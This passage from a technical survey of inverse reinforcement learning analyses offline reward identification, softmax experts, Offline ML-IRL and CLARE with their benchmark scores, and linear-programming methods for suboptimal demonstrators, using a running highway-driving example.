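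Lazzati and colleagues count it as an advantage that the theorem doesn't require the behaviour data to cover the expert's actions. But their proof holds the expert's return at its true value while the transition model varies, which matches the definition of the two scores only if the behaviour data cover those actions. Suppose moving right lowers the return by 0.5 and the behaviour data contain no moves to the left. In the pessimistic pass, moving left fails to clear the road, so the best available return is 0.2, from carrying on. The driver's recorded return is 0.5, so the algorithm reports a best score of −0.3, even though a shortfall can't be negative. The transition model used for that score contradicts the driver's own runs, in which moving left always cleared the road. Pooling the two datasets before estimating the transitions avoids the problem.

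### Why the offline guarantee stays tabular

The next table compares the sample sizes, leaving out logarithms and the cost of finding the support.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Trajectories for the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Online, tabular | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Online, linear MDP | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Offline, tabular | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4S/(\varepsilon^2d_{\min})$ |
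| Offline, linear MDP | no known result | no known result |

The obstacle in the last row is the definition of $\mathcal P_b$, which is based on a list of visited state-action pairs. In a large problem, each pair is very rare, so $d_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. With continuous states, a single pair usually has probability zero.

The list also doesn't account for what the learner could infer from linearity. Suppose moving left has features (1, 0), carrying on has features (0, 1), and drifting towards the left lane has features (0.5, 0.5). The next-state probabilities for drifting are then the average of those for the other two actions, so a learner with data on those two can infer where drifting leads. CATY-OFF-IRL places no constraint on where drifting leads if the data contain no examples of it.

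Lazzati and colleagues leave a suitable definition to future work. A natural candidate would admit only linear models that agree with the data. An unvisited pair would then count as known whenever its features are a linear combination of the features of visited pairs. In linear MDPs, pessimistic methods for offline reinforcement learning also measure coverage through features. *A Tutorial* describes how these methods need good coverage of only one policy. IRL would need more, because the worst score depends on the highest return any policy could achieve. Data that cover only the expert's features could leave that maximum almost unrestricted.

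### Partial answers from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have extended the best and worst scores to linear MDPs yet, although several papers solve related problems. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an offline imitation method for problems in which every policy's Q-function is linear in known features. The method needs on the order of $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ expert samples, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, regardless of the number of states. It returns a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, so it does not need to estimate the feasible set, but it also does not assess how compatible any particular reward is with the expert's behaviour.

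Lazzati and Metelli estimate a reward from offline expert data alone by taking the average of a bounded part of the feasible set, but their guarantees are for finite state spaces. Kim and colleagues make their linear program usable on large problems by replacing its tables with neural networks for the reward and the value function, but they leave open whether training converges to a solution.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume linear rewards and let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. A driving simulator could, for example, change the road conditions. After an initial phase that cycles through the available environments, their algorithm requests demonstrations in the environments expected to be most informative. The loss from planning with the learned reward in any of these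 environments then shrinks as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. Their theory covers finite state spaces and experts who randomise in a known way, and it requires new demonstrations, which an offline learner can't request.

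## Estimating one reward from noisily rational experts

A driver who always moves left behind a slow lorry shows that moving left is at least as good as carrying on, but not by how much. A driver who moves left 80% of the time can reveal more, provided that costlier mistakes are rarer. The *softmax* assumption makes this idea precise. The expert takes an action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)},$$

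where the *temperature* $\lambda>0$ measures how noisy the choices are. Near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action. At a very high temperature, it chooses almost at random.

Two accounts of the expert lead to this formula. In maximum-entropy IRL, the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for the randomness of its choices. In the dynamic discrete-choice models of economics, the expert always picks the best action, but each action's value includes a random shock that the observer can't see and that is redrawn at every decision. In both, the value of a state becomes $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ instead of the largest Q-value. The formula specifies exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the expert's total shortfall.

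### From choice frequencies to Q-values

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

If a driver moved left in 80 of 100 cases and carried on in the other 20, the estimated difference is $\lambda\ln 4$, or 1.39 when $\lambda=1$, with a standard error of about 0.25. Choices alone don't determine the temperature $\lambda$, because doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward leaves all choice frequencies unchanged. In the examples below, $\lambda=1$.

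A difference in Q-values is not yet a difference in rewards. In the two-step lorry example, moving left always clears the road and carrying on clears it with probability 0.2. Let $\Delta$ be how much more a clear road is worth at step 2 than a place behind the lorry. Then

$$r(\text{left})-r(\text{carry on})+0.8\,\Delta=1.39.$$

The driver likes moving left by 1.39 if $\Delta=0$, but dislikes it by 1.01 and wants the clear road if $\Delta=3$. We can't determine which value is correct from the choices at step 2, because the driver only compares actions within one state. Adding 3 to every reward on a clear road doesn't change those choices.

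Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this freedom is complete. For any choice of state values $v$, exactly one reward has $v$ as its value function and the observed policy as its softmax policy. With a finite horizon and no discounting, it is

$$r_h(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_h(a\mid s)+v_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{h+1}(s').$$

This is the reward mapping with $-\lambda\log\pi_h(a\mid s)$ in place of the disadvantages. For a deterministic driver in the highway table, only inequalities constrained the reward's 96,000 entries. A softmax driver's action frequencies determine 64,000 of those degrees of freedom and leave the 32,000 state values undetermined.

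Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi$, which only restates the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward is still enough to compare policies in the environment where the data come from. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, so both rewards give the same difference in return between any two policies. The choice of $v$ matters when the transitions change. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted expert.

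A second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the same driver also appears on a road where the lorry turns off with probability 0.9. Moving left now gains only $0.1\Delta$ later. The driver moves left 80% of the time if $\Delta=0$ but only 33% of the time if $\Delta=3$, so the learner can infer $\Delta$ from the new frequency. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing two experts with the same reward but different transitions or discount rates determines the reward up to an added constant, if their environments differ enough. Small differences are enough in theory but require much more data. With 100 choices on each road, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 0.5. If the second lorry turned off with probability 0.25, the standard error would be about 7, more than twice the quantity the learner wants to estimate.

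### Actions missing from the record

A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, so its data eventually contain every action in every state it can reach. Under this assumption, partial coverage of these states results from having too few samples. The shortage can be severe, since an action whose Q-value is 10 below the best appears about once in 22,000 visits.

When an action never appears in the data, its observed frequency is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. The data then give only a lower bound on the difference in Q-values. If the driver moved left in all 100 cases, the probability of carrying on is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence, so the Q-values differ by at least 3.5. The true difference could be 5 or 500. A common remedy is to replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but that minimum then determines the estimate. A minimum of 1% gives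 a log-probability of −4.6, and a minimum of 0.01% gives −9.2.

The coarse highway table can also make a consistent driver's choices look random, in which case the softmax model assigns the actions nearly equal Q-values. Action frequencies from a single environment can't reveal this error, because for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward that fits it.

### Maximum likelihood in a learned world

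Real problems have too many states for counting frequencies, so learners fit a parametrised reward $r_\theta$ instead. In 2023, Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, proposed Offline ML-IRL, which searches for the reward that makes the expert's recorded choices most likely:

1. Fit a *world model* $\hat p$, an estimate of the transitions, to a large dataset that need not come from the expert.
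2. Give each state-action pair a penalty $U(s,a)$, more negative where the world model is less certain. In the experiments, several neural networks predict the next state, and the penalty is the largest uncertainty that any of them reports.
3. Improve a softmax policy for the reward $r_\theta+U$ inside the world model.
4. Simulate a run of that policy and compare it with a real expert run. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the reward on what the expert did and lower it on what the simulated policy did.
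5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

With $\pi_\theta$ as the softmax policy for $r_\theta+U$ in the world model, the quantity to maximise is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

RLP subtracts its penalty from the reward it returns, but here $U$ acts only during planning. If the reward can take any value on each pair, the sum $r_\theta+U$ must reproduce the expert's frequencies, so a penalty of 0.5 on carrying on makes the fitted reward for carrying on 0.5 higher. The fitted reward is therefore raised most where the model is least certain, and anyone who plans with it needs to apply the penalty again. With a more restricted family of rewards, the penalty can change the fit itself.

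The expert's runs come from the real environment and the simulated ones from the model, so the algorithm maximises a surrogate $\hat L$. Zeng and colleagues bound the difference by

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma\,C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big\|p(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,\qquad C_v=\frac{C_r+C_u+\ln A}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $C_r$ and $C_u$ are the largest possible reward and penalty, and $d^E$ is the expert's discounted visitation distribution. Model errors count only in proportion to how often the expert visits each pair. Let $Z_E$ be the number of pairs the expert visits and $S_E$ the number of states. If the transition data cover all those pairs evenly and contain at least about

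$$\frac{4\gamma^2C_v^2\,Z_E\,S_E}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{Z_E}{\delta}$$

samples, up to a modest factor, then the best reward for the surrogate has a likelihood within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take 240 pairs and 80 states, rewards and penalties of at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$. For $\varepsilon=10$, an average discrepancy of 0.1 per step, the theorem asks for about 11 trillion samples.

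Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data need to cover only what the expert visits, not the whole environment. The two requirements coincide for an expert who follows the softmax formula exactly, because such an expert sometimes takes every action in every state it can reach. The only remaining advantage is that the bound weights errors by how often the expert visits each state-action pair, so errors on rarely visited pairs add little to it.

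The theorem concerns likelihood and doesn't bound the error in the reward. It also treats the expected likelihood of the expert's choices as known, so it accounts for the number of transition samples but not for the sampling error from limited demonstrations. And the best attainable likelihood is defined within the estimated, penalised world model. Suppose the true $\Delta$ is 3 and the learner knows this, but its model gives the lorry a 0.5 chance of turning off instead of the true 0.2. The learner will conclude that the driver dislikes moving left by 0.11, when the true figure is 1.01. Its reward still reproduces the 80/20 split exactly, so the error doesn't lower the likelihood.

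Two further theorems concern the algorithm's convergence. After $K$ iterations, the average squared gradient of the surrogate shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, apart from errors in the estimated Q-values. If the reward is linear in known features, every point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum.

### How CLARE spreads its trust

CLARE takes caution into account when it updates the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, start from a small expert dataset and a larger or more varied one of lower quality. Like Offline ML-IRL, their method alternates between improving a policy in a learned model and updating the reward. Each reward update minimises

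$$Z_\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{all data}}[\beta\,r]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r),$$

where $\psi$ keeps the reward from growing without limit and $Z_\beta$ makes the weights balance. The first term lowers the reward on pairs that the policy visits in simulation. The second raises it on expert pairs. The third uses a weight $\beta(s,a)$ to adjust the reward on every recorded pair, according to how uncertain the model is there.

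Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 others. The model is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000, and 500 of the 2,000 uncertain pairs are expert pairs. CLARE sets $\beta=-2$ on those 500, which exactly cancels their weight in the expert term. It sets $\beta=0.125$ on the 8,000 confident pairs, which spreads the lost 10% of the expert's weight evenly over them. The remaining pairs get $\beta=0$. This draws the policy towards what the expert did where the model is reliable, and otherwise towards pairs the model is confident about, including those from poor drivers. The user chooses a threshold $u$ that determines which pairs count as uncertain.

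The choice of weights comes from a bound on how much less the learned policy $\pi$ earns than the expert. For true rewards between −1 and 1 and returns averaged per step, Yue and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\big]+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d^{\pi},\tilde d^{E})+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde d^{E},d^{E}).$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions. The first term measures the model's error on the policy's simulated visits $\hat d^{\pi}$. The second measures how far the policy departs from the recorded expert visits $\tilde d^E$, and the third measures how far the recorded visits are from the expert's true visits $d^E$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the first factor is 198. Returns can differ by at most 2, so a model error of just over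 1% makes the bound vacuous.

The learned reward doesn't appear in the bound. Any policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert earns nearly the same return as the expert under every bounded reward, regardless of how the policy was obtained.

### Benchmark scores from 2023

Both papers test their methods on simulated walking robots, using data from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The learner never sees the true reward, but its final policy is scored by the total true reward it collects in a run. Depending on the dataset, the extra data comes from an untrained policy ("random"), a half-trained one ("medium"), or a mixture.

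The next table gives CLARE's scores, averaged over seven training runs, with the best baseline score in brackets. The five baselines were behavioural cloning, the offline IRL methods IQ-Learn and AVRIL, the imitation method EDM, and MOMAX, a plain combination of maximum-entropy IRL with offline reinforcement learning.

| Task | 5,000 expert + 5,000 random pairs | 5,000 expert + 5,000 medium pairs | 10,000 expert pairs | Expert data |
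|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,874 (257) | 3,613 (1,677) | 4,991 (2,445) | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,892 (524) | 2,135 (2,050) | 2,605 (2,854) | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 (1,000) | 3,879 (2,146) | 3,940 (1,798) | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 (124) | 4,889 (2,958) | 4,975 (3,751) | 10,749 |

CLARE leads in 11 of 12 cases, but Yue and colleagues tried three values of the threshold $u$ in each case and reported the highest score. Choosing $u$ this way requires running the policies in the real environment, which a truly offline learner can't do. On Walker2d with random data, the scores for the three values were 2,897, 2,990 and 1,083.

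More data helped only if it was relevant. On HalfCheetah, 5,000 expert pairs alone gave 1,714. Adding medium data raised this to 4,889, while adding random data lowered it to 1,114.

Zeng and colleagues used five expert runs, or 5,000 pairs, and far larger transition datasets. The medium dataset has a million transitions, and medium-expert adds another million from an expert-level policy. Medium-replay contains all the transitions a policy generated during part of its training. Behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, another imitation method, use only the expert runs. The scores are averages over six training runs.

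| Task | Offline ML-IRL: medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, three datasets | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888–3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437–841 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237–960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL has the best score in six of the nine cases and loses the three on Hopper, some narrowly and some clearly. The expert runs are the same in every column, so the rise on HalfCheetah from 63% to 92% of the expert's score comes from better transition data, as the coverage theory predicts. On Walker2d the gain is small, and the policy reaches only 78% of the expert's score even with the best dataset. With a single expert run, the method reached 10,812 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,799 for cloning.

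Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's collapse on HalfCheetah to its tendency to match all the data when expert runs are few. CLARE's weights make this plausible. If the model is uncertain about 80% of the expert pairs, CLARE spreads 80% of the expert's weight over the confident pairs, and in a million transitions nearly all of those come from non-expert data. The mix of data was very different in the original tests by Yue and colleagues, where CLARE still scored 4,978 with 5,000 expert pairs and 50,000 medium ones. Differences in tuning may also have contributed to the gap between the two results.

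### Good performance without the true reward

These scores show that a policy trained alongside the learned reward does well, but they don't measure whether that reward is the true one. Behavior cloning, which learns no reward, gets scores on the same scale.

Both papers also test the reward separately. Yue and colleagues trained a new policy in the real simulator with CLARE's reward and found that it learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward. Zeng and colleagues used the reward learned from the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then ran an offline reinforcement learning method on them. The resulting policies did about as well as those from running Offline ML-IRL directly.

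These tests show that the rewards are useful beyond the policy learned alongside them, but not that they are correct, because the robot and its physics stayed the same. Under the softmax model, the reward $\lambda\log\pi$ ranks all policies in the same environment exactly as the true reward does, so it would pass both tests even though it encodes only the expert's policy. A test could distinguish this reward from the true one by changing the dynamics, for example by making one of the robot's legs heavier, or by comparing the learned reward with a known one after fixing the free state values.

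### Fixing the free values, 2025 and 2026

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* takes the second route. Its method, GenPQR, requires the user to state the average reward in each state under a chosen mix of actions. The simplest case is an *anchor*, an action whose reward the user knows. GenPQR then estimates the expert's policy with any classifier and solves a linear equation for the one reward that satisfies this constraint.

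The experiments compare estimates with the true reward in a synthetic environment where the anchor does have zero reward. With 200 runs, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its Q-function from anchor actions alone. In a test with 20 actions, the learner also received a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions, from which it could infer the average reward in each state. With 5,000 runs, its error was 0.21, against 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor.

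This is evidence of reward recovery, but it depends on the constraint being true. For instance, setting the reward for carrying on to zero in every state rules out a driver who enjoys a clear road for its own sake, because that driver gets more reward from carrying on there than behind a lorry. The guarantee also weakens when the expert is nearly deterministic, because the error term grows like $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$ as the smallest choice probability $\pi_{\min}$ falls.

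*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the values by a mathematical convention. Of all rewards that fit the policy, it picks the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's visits. For $N$ recorded steps in $d$ continuous dimensions, the squared error shrinks like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the Q-function is. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same rate for a related problem in which the shaping term is fixed. With $\beta=1$ and the 25 numbers of the original driving log ($d=25$), halving the squared error takes about 11,600 times as much data. The estimate converges to the reward picked by the convention, which the paper explicitly does not equate with the expert's own.

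Other recent work improves the fitting but does not reduce the ambiguity in the reward. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) studies global optimality for maximum-likelihood IRL with overparametrised rewards, but assumes the transitions are known. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines the likelihood with deliberately low Q-values for poorly covered actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes Offline ML-IRL as essentially a neural version of an estimator economists already used for discrete choices, and notes that one could add conservatism to any method in that family.

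Data from several environments remain the most direct way to separate immediate from later rewards. One version of Villin and colleagues' active method can select every environment before the expert demonstrates anything, because its selection rule depends only on the transitions and the reward features. This version suits studies that can collect data only once.

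## Imperfect and multiple demonstrators

The softmax model allows the expert to make mistakes but also fixes how often each mistake occurs. A weaker assumption limits only the total return lost to mistakes. The learner is given a number $\varepsilon$ and keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's return is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. When $\varepsilon=0$, these rewards form the ordinary feasible set.

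### A limit on the shortfall

In terms of visitation distributions, the demonstrator satisfies the limit if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{E}(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)\le\varepsilon.$$

Each inequality is linear in the reward. In a finite problem, the learner needs to check only deterministic policies, so the rewards that satisfy every inequality form a polyhedron. The largest value of the left side is the (non)compatibility score. The earlier threshold on that score was the user's tolerance, whereas $\varepsilon$ here is a factual claim about the person demonstrating.

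Take one state, one step and two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $g$ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2. A demonstrator who takes action 2 with probability $p$ falls short by $pg$ if $g$ is positive and by $(1-p)|g|$ if it is negative, so the limit allows

$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\le g\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

| Demonstrator | $g$ allowed with $\varepsilon=0$ | $g$ allowed with $\varepsilon=0.2$ |
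|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 1 |
| Takes action 1 in 80% of cases | 0 only | −0.25 to 1 |
| Takes each action half the time | 0 only | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Always takes action 2 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0.2 |

For the demonstrator who always takes action 1, 50% of possible reward pairs pass without the allowance and 68% pass with an allowance of 0.2. The allowance has a larger effect for demonstrators who randomise. A perfectly rational demonstrator randomises only between equally good actions, so with $\varepsilon=0$ any randomness means $g$ must be zero.

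In the last row, a suboptimal demonstrator adds information that an optimal one cannot provide. One person is optimal and always takes action 1, while another always takes action 2 and loses at most 0.2 by doing so. The first person's choices show that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, so $g \geq 0$, and the limit on the second person's loss means that $g \leq 0.2$. Together, these bounds leave 18% of the possible reward pairs.

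### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this combination in longer, discounted tasks. They require the weaker expert's shortfall to be at most $\xi$ from every state, not just the usual starting states. In the reward mapping, this limits the disadvantages of actions that the weaker expert takes and the optimal one does not. If both experts are deterministic, each of those disadvantages is at most $\xi$, whereas the limit without the weaker expert is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma=0.9$. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no further limit.

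The smaller set is no cheaper to learn. Poiani and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action and receives a next state plus one action from every expert. For accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, they prove that the worst case requires at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)\quad\text{queries, and}\quad\frac{q^2S\log(1/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{when } q=\frac{\xi}{\pi_{\min}}<1.$$

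Here $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which a weaker expert takes any action, and $\xi$ is the largest declared shortfall. The first expression is the number of samples needed with an optimal expert alone. The second arises because the limit on an action's disadvantage depends on how often the weaker expert takes that action. In the one-state example, the limit is $\xi/p$. After $n$ observations the learner knows $p$ to within about $\sqrt{p/n}$, which shifts the limit by about $q/\sqrt{pn}$. This shift equals $\varepsilon$ when $n=q^2/(p\,\varepsilon^2)$.

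Sampling every state-action pair equally often matches the larger of the two lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when $q\le 1$. When $q>1$, the upper and lower bounds differ. For a problem the size of the highway table, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$ and ignoring constants, the second bound exceeds the first only if a weaker expert takes some action less than about once in 8,300 decisions. Poiani and colleagues leave learning from a fixed dataset to future work.

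### A linear program for offline data

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, do work from a fixed dataset: $N$ runs of length $H$ from a single expert. Their method uses the fact that finding the best policy is a linear program with two forms:

- The *primal* form looks for the lowest state values $v$ that are never below an action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
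- The *dual* form looks for the visitation distribution with the highest return. The distribution must be non-negative and must balance: visits to a state have to equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere.

The primal and dual forms have the same optimum. Any $v$ that meets the primal conditions therefore gives an upper limit on every policy's return, and the expert is optimal if its return reaches that limit. The difference between the limit and the expert's return is the *duality gap*, and the method accepts a reward if the gap is below a chosen slack $\varepsilon_g$ for some such $v$.

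An offline learner has to replace the true quantities with recorded frequencies. Let $\hat d$ be the expert's recorded visitation distribution, $\hat p$ the recorded transition frequencies and $\mu$ the starting distribution. In the version used for the experiments, a reward passes if some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ge r(s,a)\quad\text{for every recorded pair, and}$$

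$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s)+\varepsilon_x\max_s|v(s)|-\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\varepsilon_g.$$

The term with $\varepsilon_x$ allows for sampling error in the balance conditions. The expert's visitation distribution meets the dual conditions automatically, so these conditions do not restrict the reward.

The guarantee compares the expert with policies in a *confidence set*, whose visitation probabilities are at most $B$ times the expert's on every pair the expert visits. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, under every reward that passes, the expert's return is within

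$$\varepsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+B\sqrt{\frac{2SA\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the return of any policy in the set. For fixed $B$ and long runs, the error shrinks like $\sqrt{SA/N}$. The second term is the cost of cutting the runs off after $H$ steps, and no number of runs reduces it. In the experiments, with $\gamma=0.95$, $H=20$ and $B=100$, it is about 36, although returns on this scale can differ by at most 2. Bringing the second and last terms down to 0.1 each, for 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.1$, would take runs of 135 steps and about 120 million of them.

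The guarantee also doesn't cover actions the expert never takes. The definition of the confidence set allows policies that take them, but the proof works only for policies that stay on pairs the expert visits. Suppose the expert in the one-state example always takes action 1, and the candidate reward for that action is −1. With unlimited data, $\varepsilon_x$ is negligible and this reward passes with $v=-1/(1-\gamma)$. The method assigns a reward of 0 to every unrecorded pair, so always taking action 2 beats the expert by 1. If the expert is deterministic, no other policy stays on the recorded pairs, so the theorem only compares the expert with itself.

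The zero reward always passes, with $v=0$. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that maximises the difference in return between the expert and a policy known to be worse, such as one that acts at random. The zero reward scores 0 on this measure, so any reward that gives the expert a higher return than the worse policy beats it. The choice is still a linear program, but the learner needs some recorded runs of the worse policy. If a person prefers one recorded run to another by some margin, the learner can also add that preference as a linear constraint, which the zero reward violates. Reducing $\varepsilon_g$ to zero generally leaves only the zero reward, because the sampling allowance then forces $v$ to zero.

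In simulated problems with 10 states, the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other, and the expert took the better action 52% of the time. Across 200 repetitions per sample size, the linear program generally led to policies closer to optimal than Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method did. An expert who chooses between the actions 52/48 is exactly optimal only if both are equally good. The recovered preference for the better action must therefore come from the slack and from the comparison with a random policy, which takes that action 50% of the time.

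### Intersecting several imperfect demonstrators

In 2026, Kim and colleagues extended the approach to data in which nobody is optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a visitation distribution $d^k$ and a declared shortfall $\varepsilon_k$. A reward is feasible if one set of values $v$ satisfies the primal conditions and also

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d^k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

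The same $v$ can be used for all the demonstrators because the best possible return doesn't depend on who is demonstrating. Rewards are again non-negative and add up to 1, so every shortfall is between 0 and 1.

Every new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward in the set. Suppose a first demonstrator always takes action 1 and has a declared shortfall of 0.2, so that $g$ lies between −0.2 and 1. A second demonstrator who behaves identically has a shortfall of at most 0.2 under these rewards, so a declared shortfall of 0.3 leaves the set unchanged. A second demonstrator who always takes action 2 could have a shortfall of up to 1, so any declared value below 1 shrinks the set.

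A new demonstrator who visits new state-action pairs shrinks the feasible reward set if their declared shortfall is small enough. All existing demonstrators are optimal under a reward that is equal on all pairs visited so far and zero elsewhere. A newcomer who spends a fraction $\alpha$ of the time on new pairs falls short under this reward by $\alpha$ divided by the number of old pairs. The newcomer excludes the reward if the declared shortfall is lower than that. With 100 old pairs and 20% of the time on new ones, the declared shortfall must be below 0.002.

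An intersection also prevents a majority of poor demonstrators from outweighing a good one. Suppose one person takes action 1 in 95% of cases, with a declared shortfall of 0.05, and twenty others always take action 2, with a declared shortfall of 1. The first person's constraint keeps $g$ above −0.053, and the others add no further restriction. A maximum-entropy method that assumes the same temperature for everyone fits the pooled choices and returns $g=-1$, the strongest possible preference for the wrong action. Kim and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even if the method sets each person's temperature from their declared shortfall, and they give a similar example for methods that learn from rankings.

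### Two recovery guarantees

Nobody demonstrates the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which is optimal under every target reward. Kim and colleagues measure recovery by the largest shortfall of $\pi^*$ under any reward in the intersection. If this *recovery gap* is zero, $\pi^*$ is optimal under every reward in the intersection. Both guarantees assume that the data are *consistent*, meaning that the declared shortfalls exclude none of the target rewards.

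The first guarantee needs demonstrators close to $\pi^*$. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, with visitation distribution $\bar d$ and average declared shortfall $\bar\varepsilon$,

$$\text{recovery gap}\le\sum_{s,a}\big|\bar d(s,a)-d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big|+\bar\varepsilon.$$

Under any reward in the set, the average demonstrator's return is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ below optimal. No reward exceeds 1, so replacing this demonstrator with $\pi^*$ changes the return by at most the first term. For the person who takes action 1 in 95% of cases, the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.053.

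Kim and colleagues present the second guarantee as one that needs sufficient coverage but no near-optimal demonstrator. It bounds the recovery gap by $\delta$ if every reward $\tilde r$ that makes $\pi^*$ more than $\delta$ short has a matching demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ under which $\pi^*$ is optimal, such that

- the return of $\pi^*$ exceeds that of $k$ by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$;
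- the shortfall of $k$ under $r'$ is between $\varepsilon_k-\delta$ and $\varepsilon_k$, so the declared value is nearly tight.

Under $\tilde r$, the shortfall of $k$ equals the shortfall of $\pi^*$, which is more than $\delta$, plus the lead of $\pi^*$ over $k$, which is more than $\varepsilon_k-\delta$. The sum exceeds $\varepsilon_k$, so the constraint for $k$ excludes $\tilde r$. For any $\delta>0$, if a slightly stronger version of the condition holds, finitely many demonstrators are enough.

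These conditions are much harder to meet than the word "coverage" suggests. Let $\tilde r$ put all the reward on one pair that $\pi^*$ never visits. Then $\pi^*$ has zero return under $\tilde r$, so it cannot outperform any demonstrator. Since no demonstrator outperforms $\pi^*$ under $r'$, the first condition fails for all of them. The theorem can therefore apply only if $\delta$ is at least the highest visitation probability that any policy can achieve on such a pair. In the one-state example that probability is 1, so the guarantee is vacuous.

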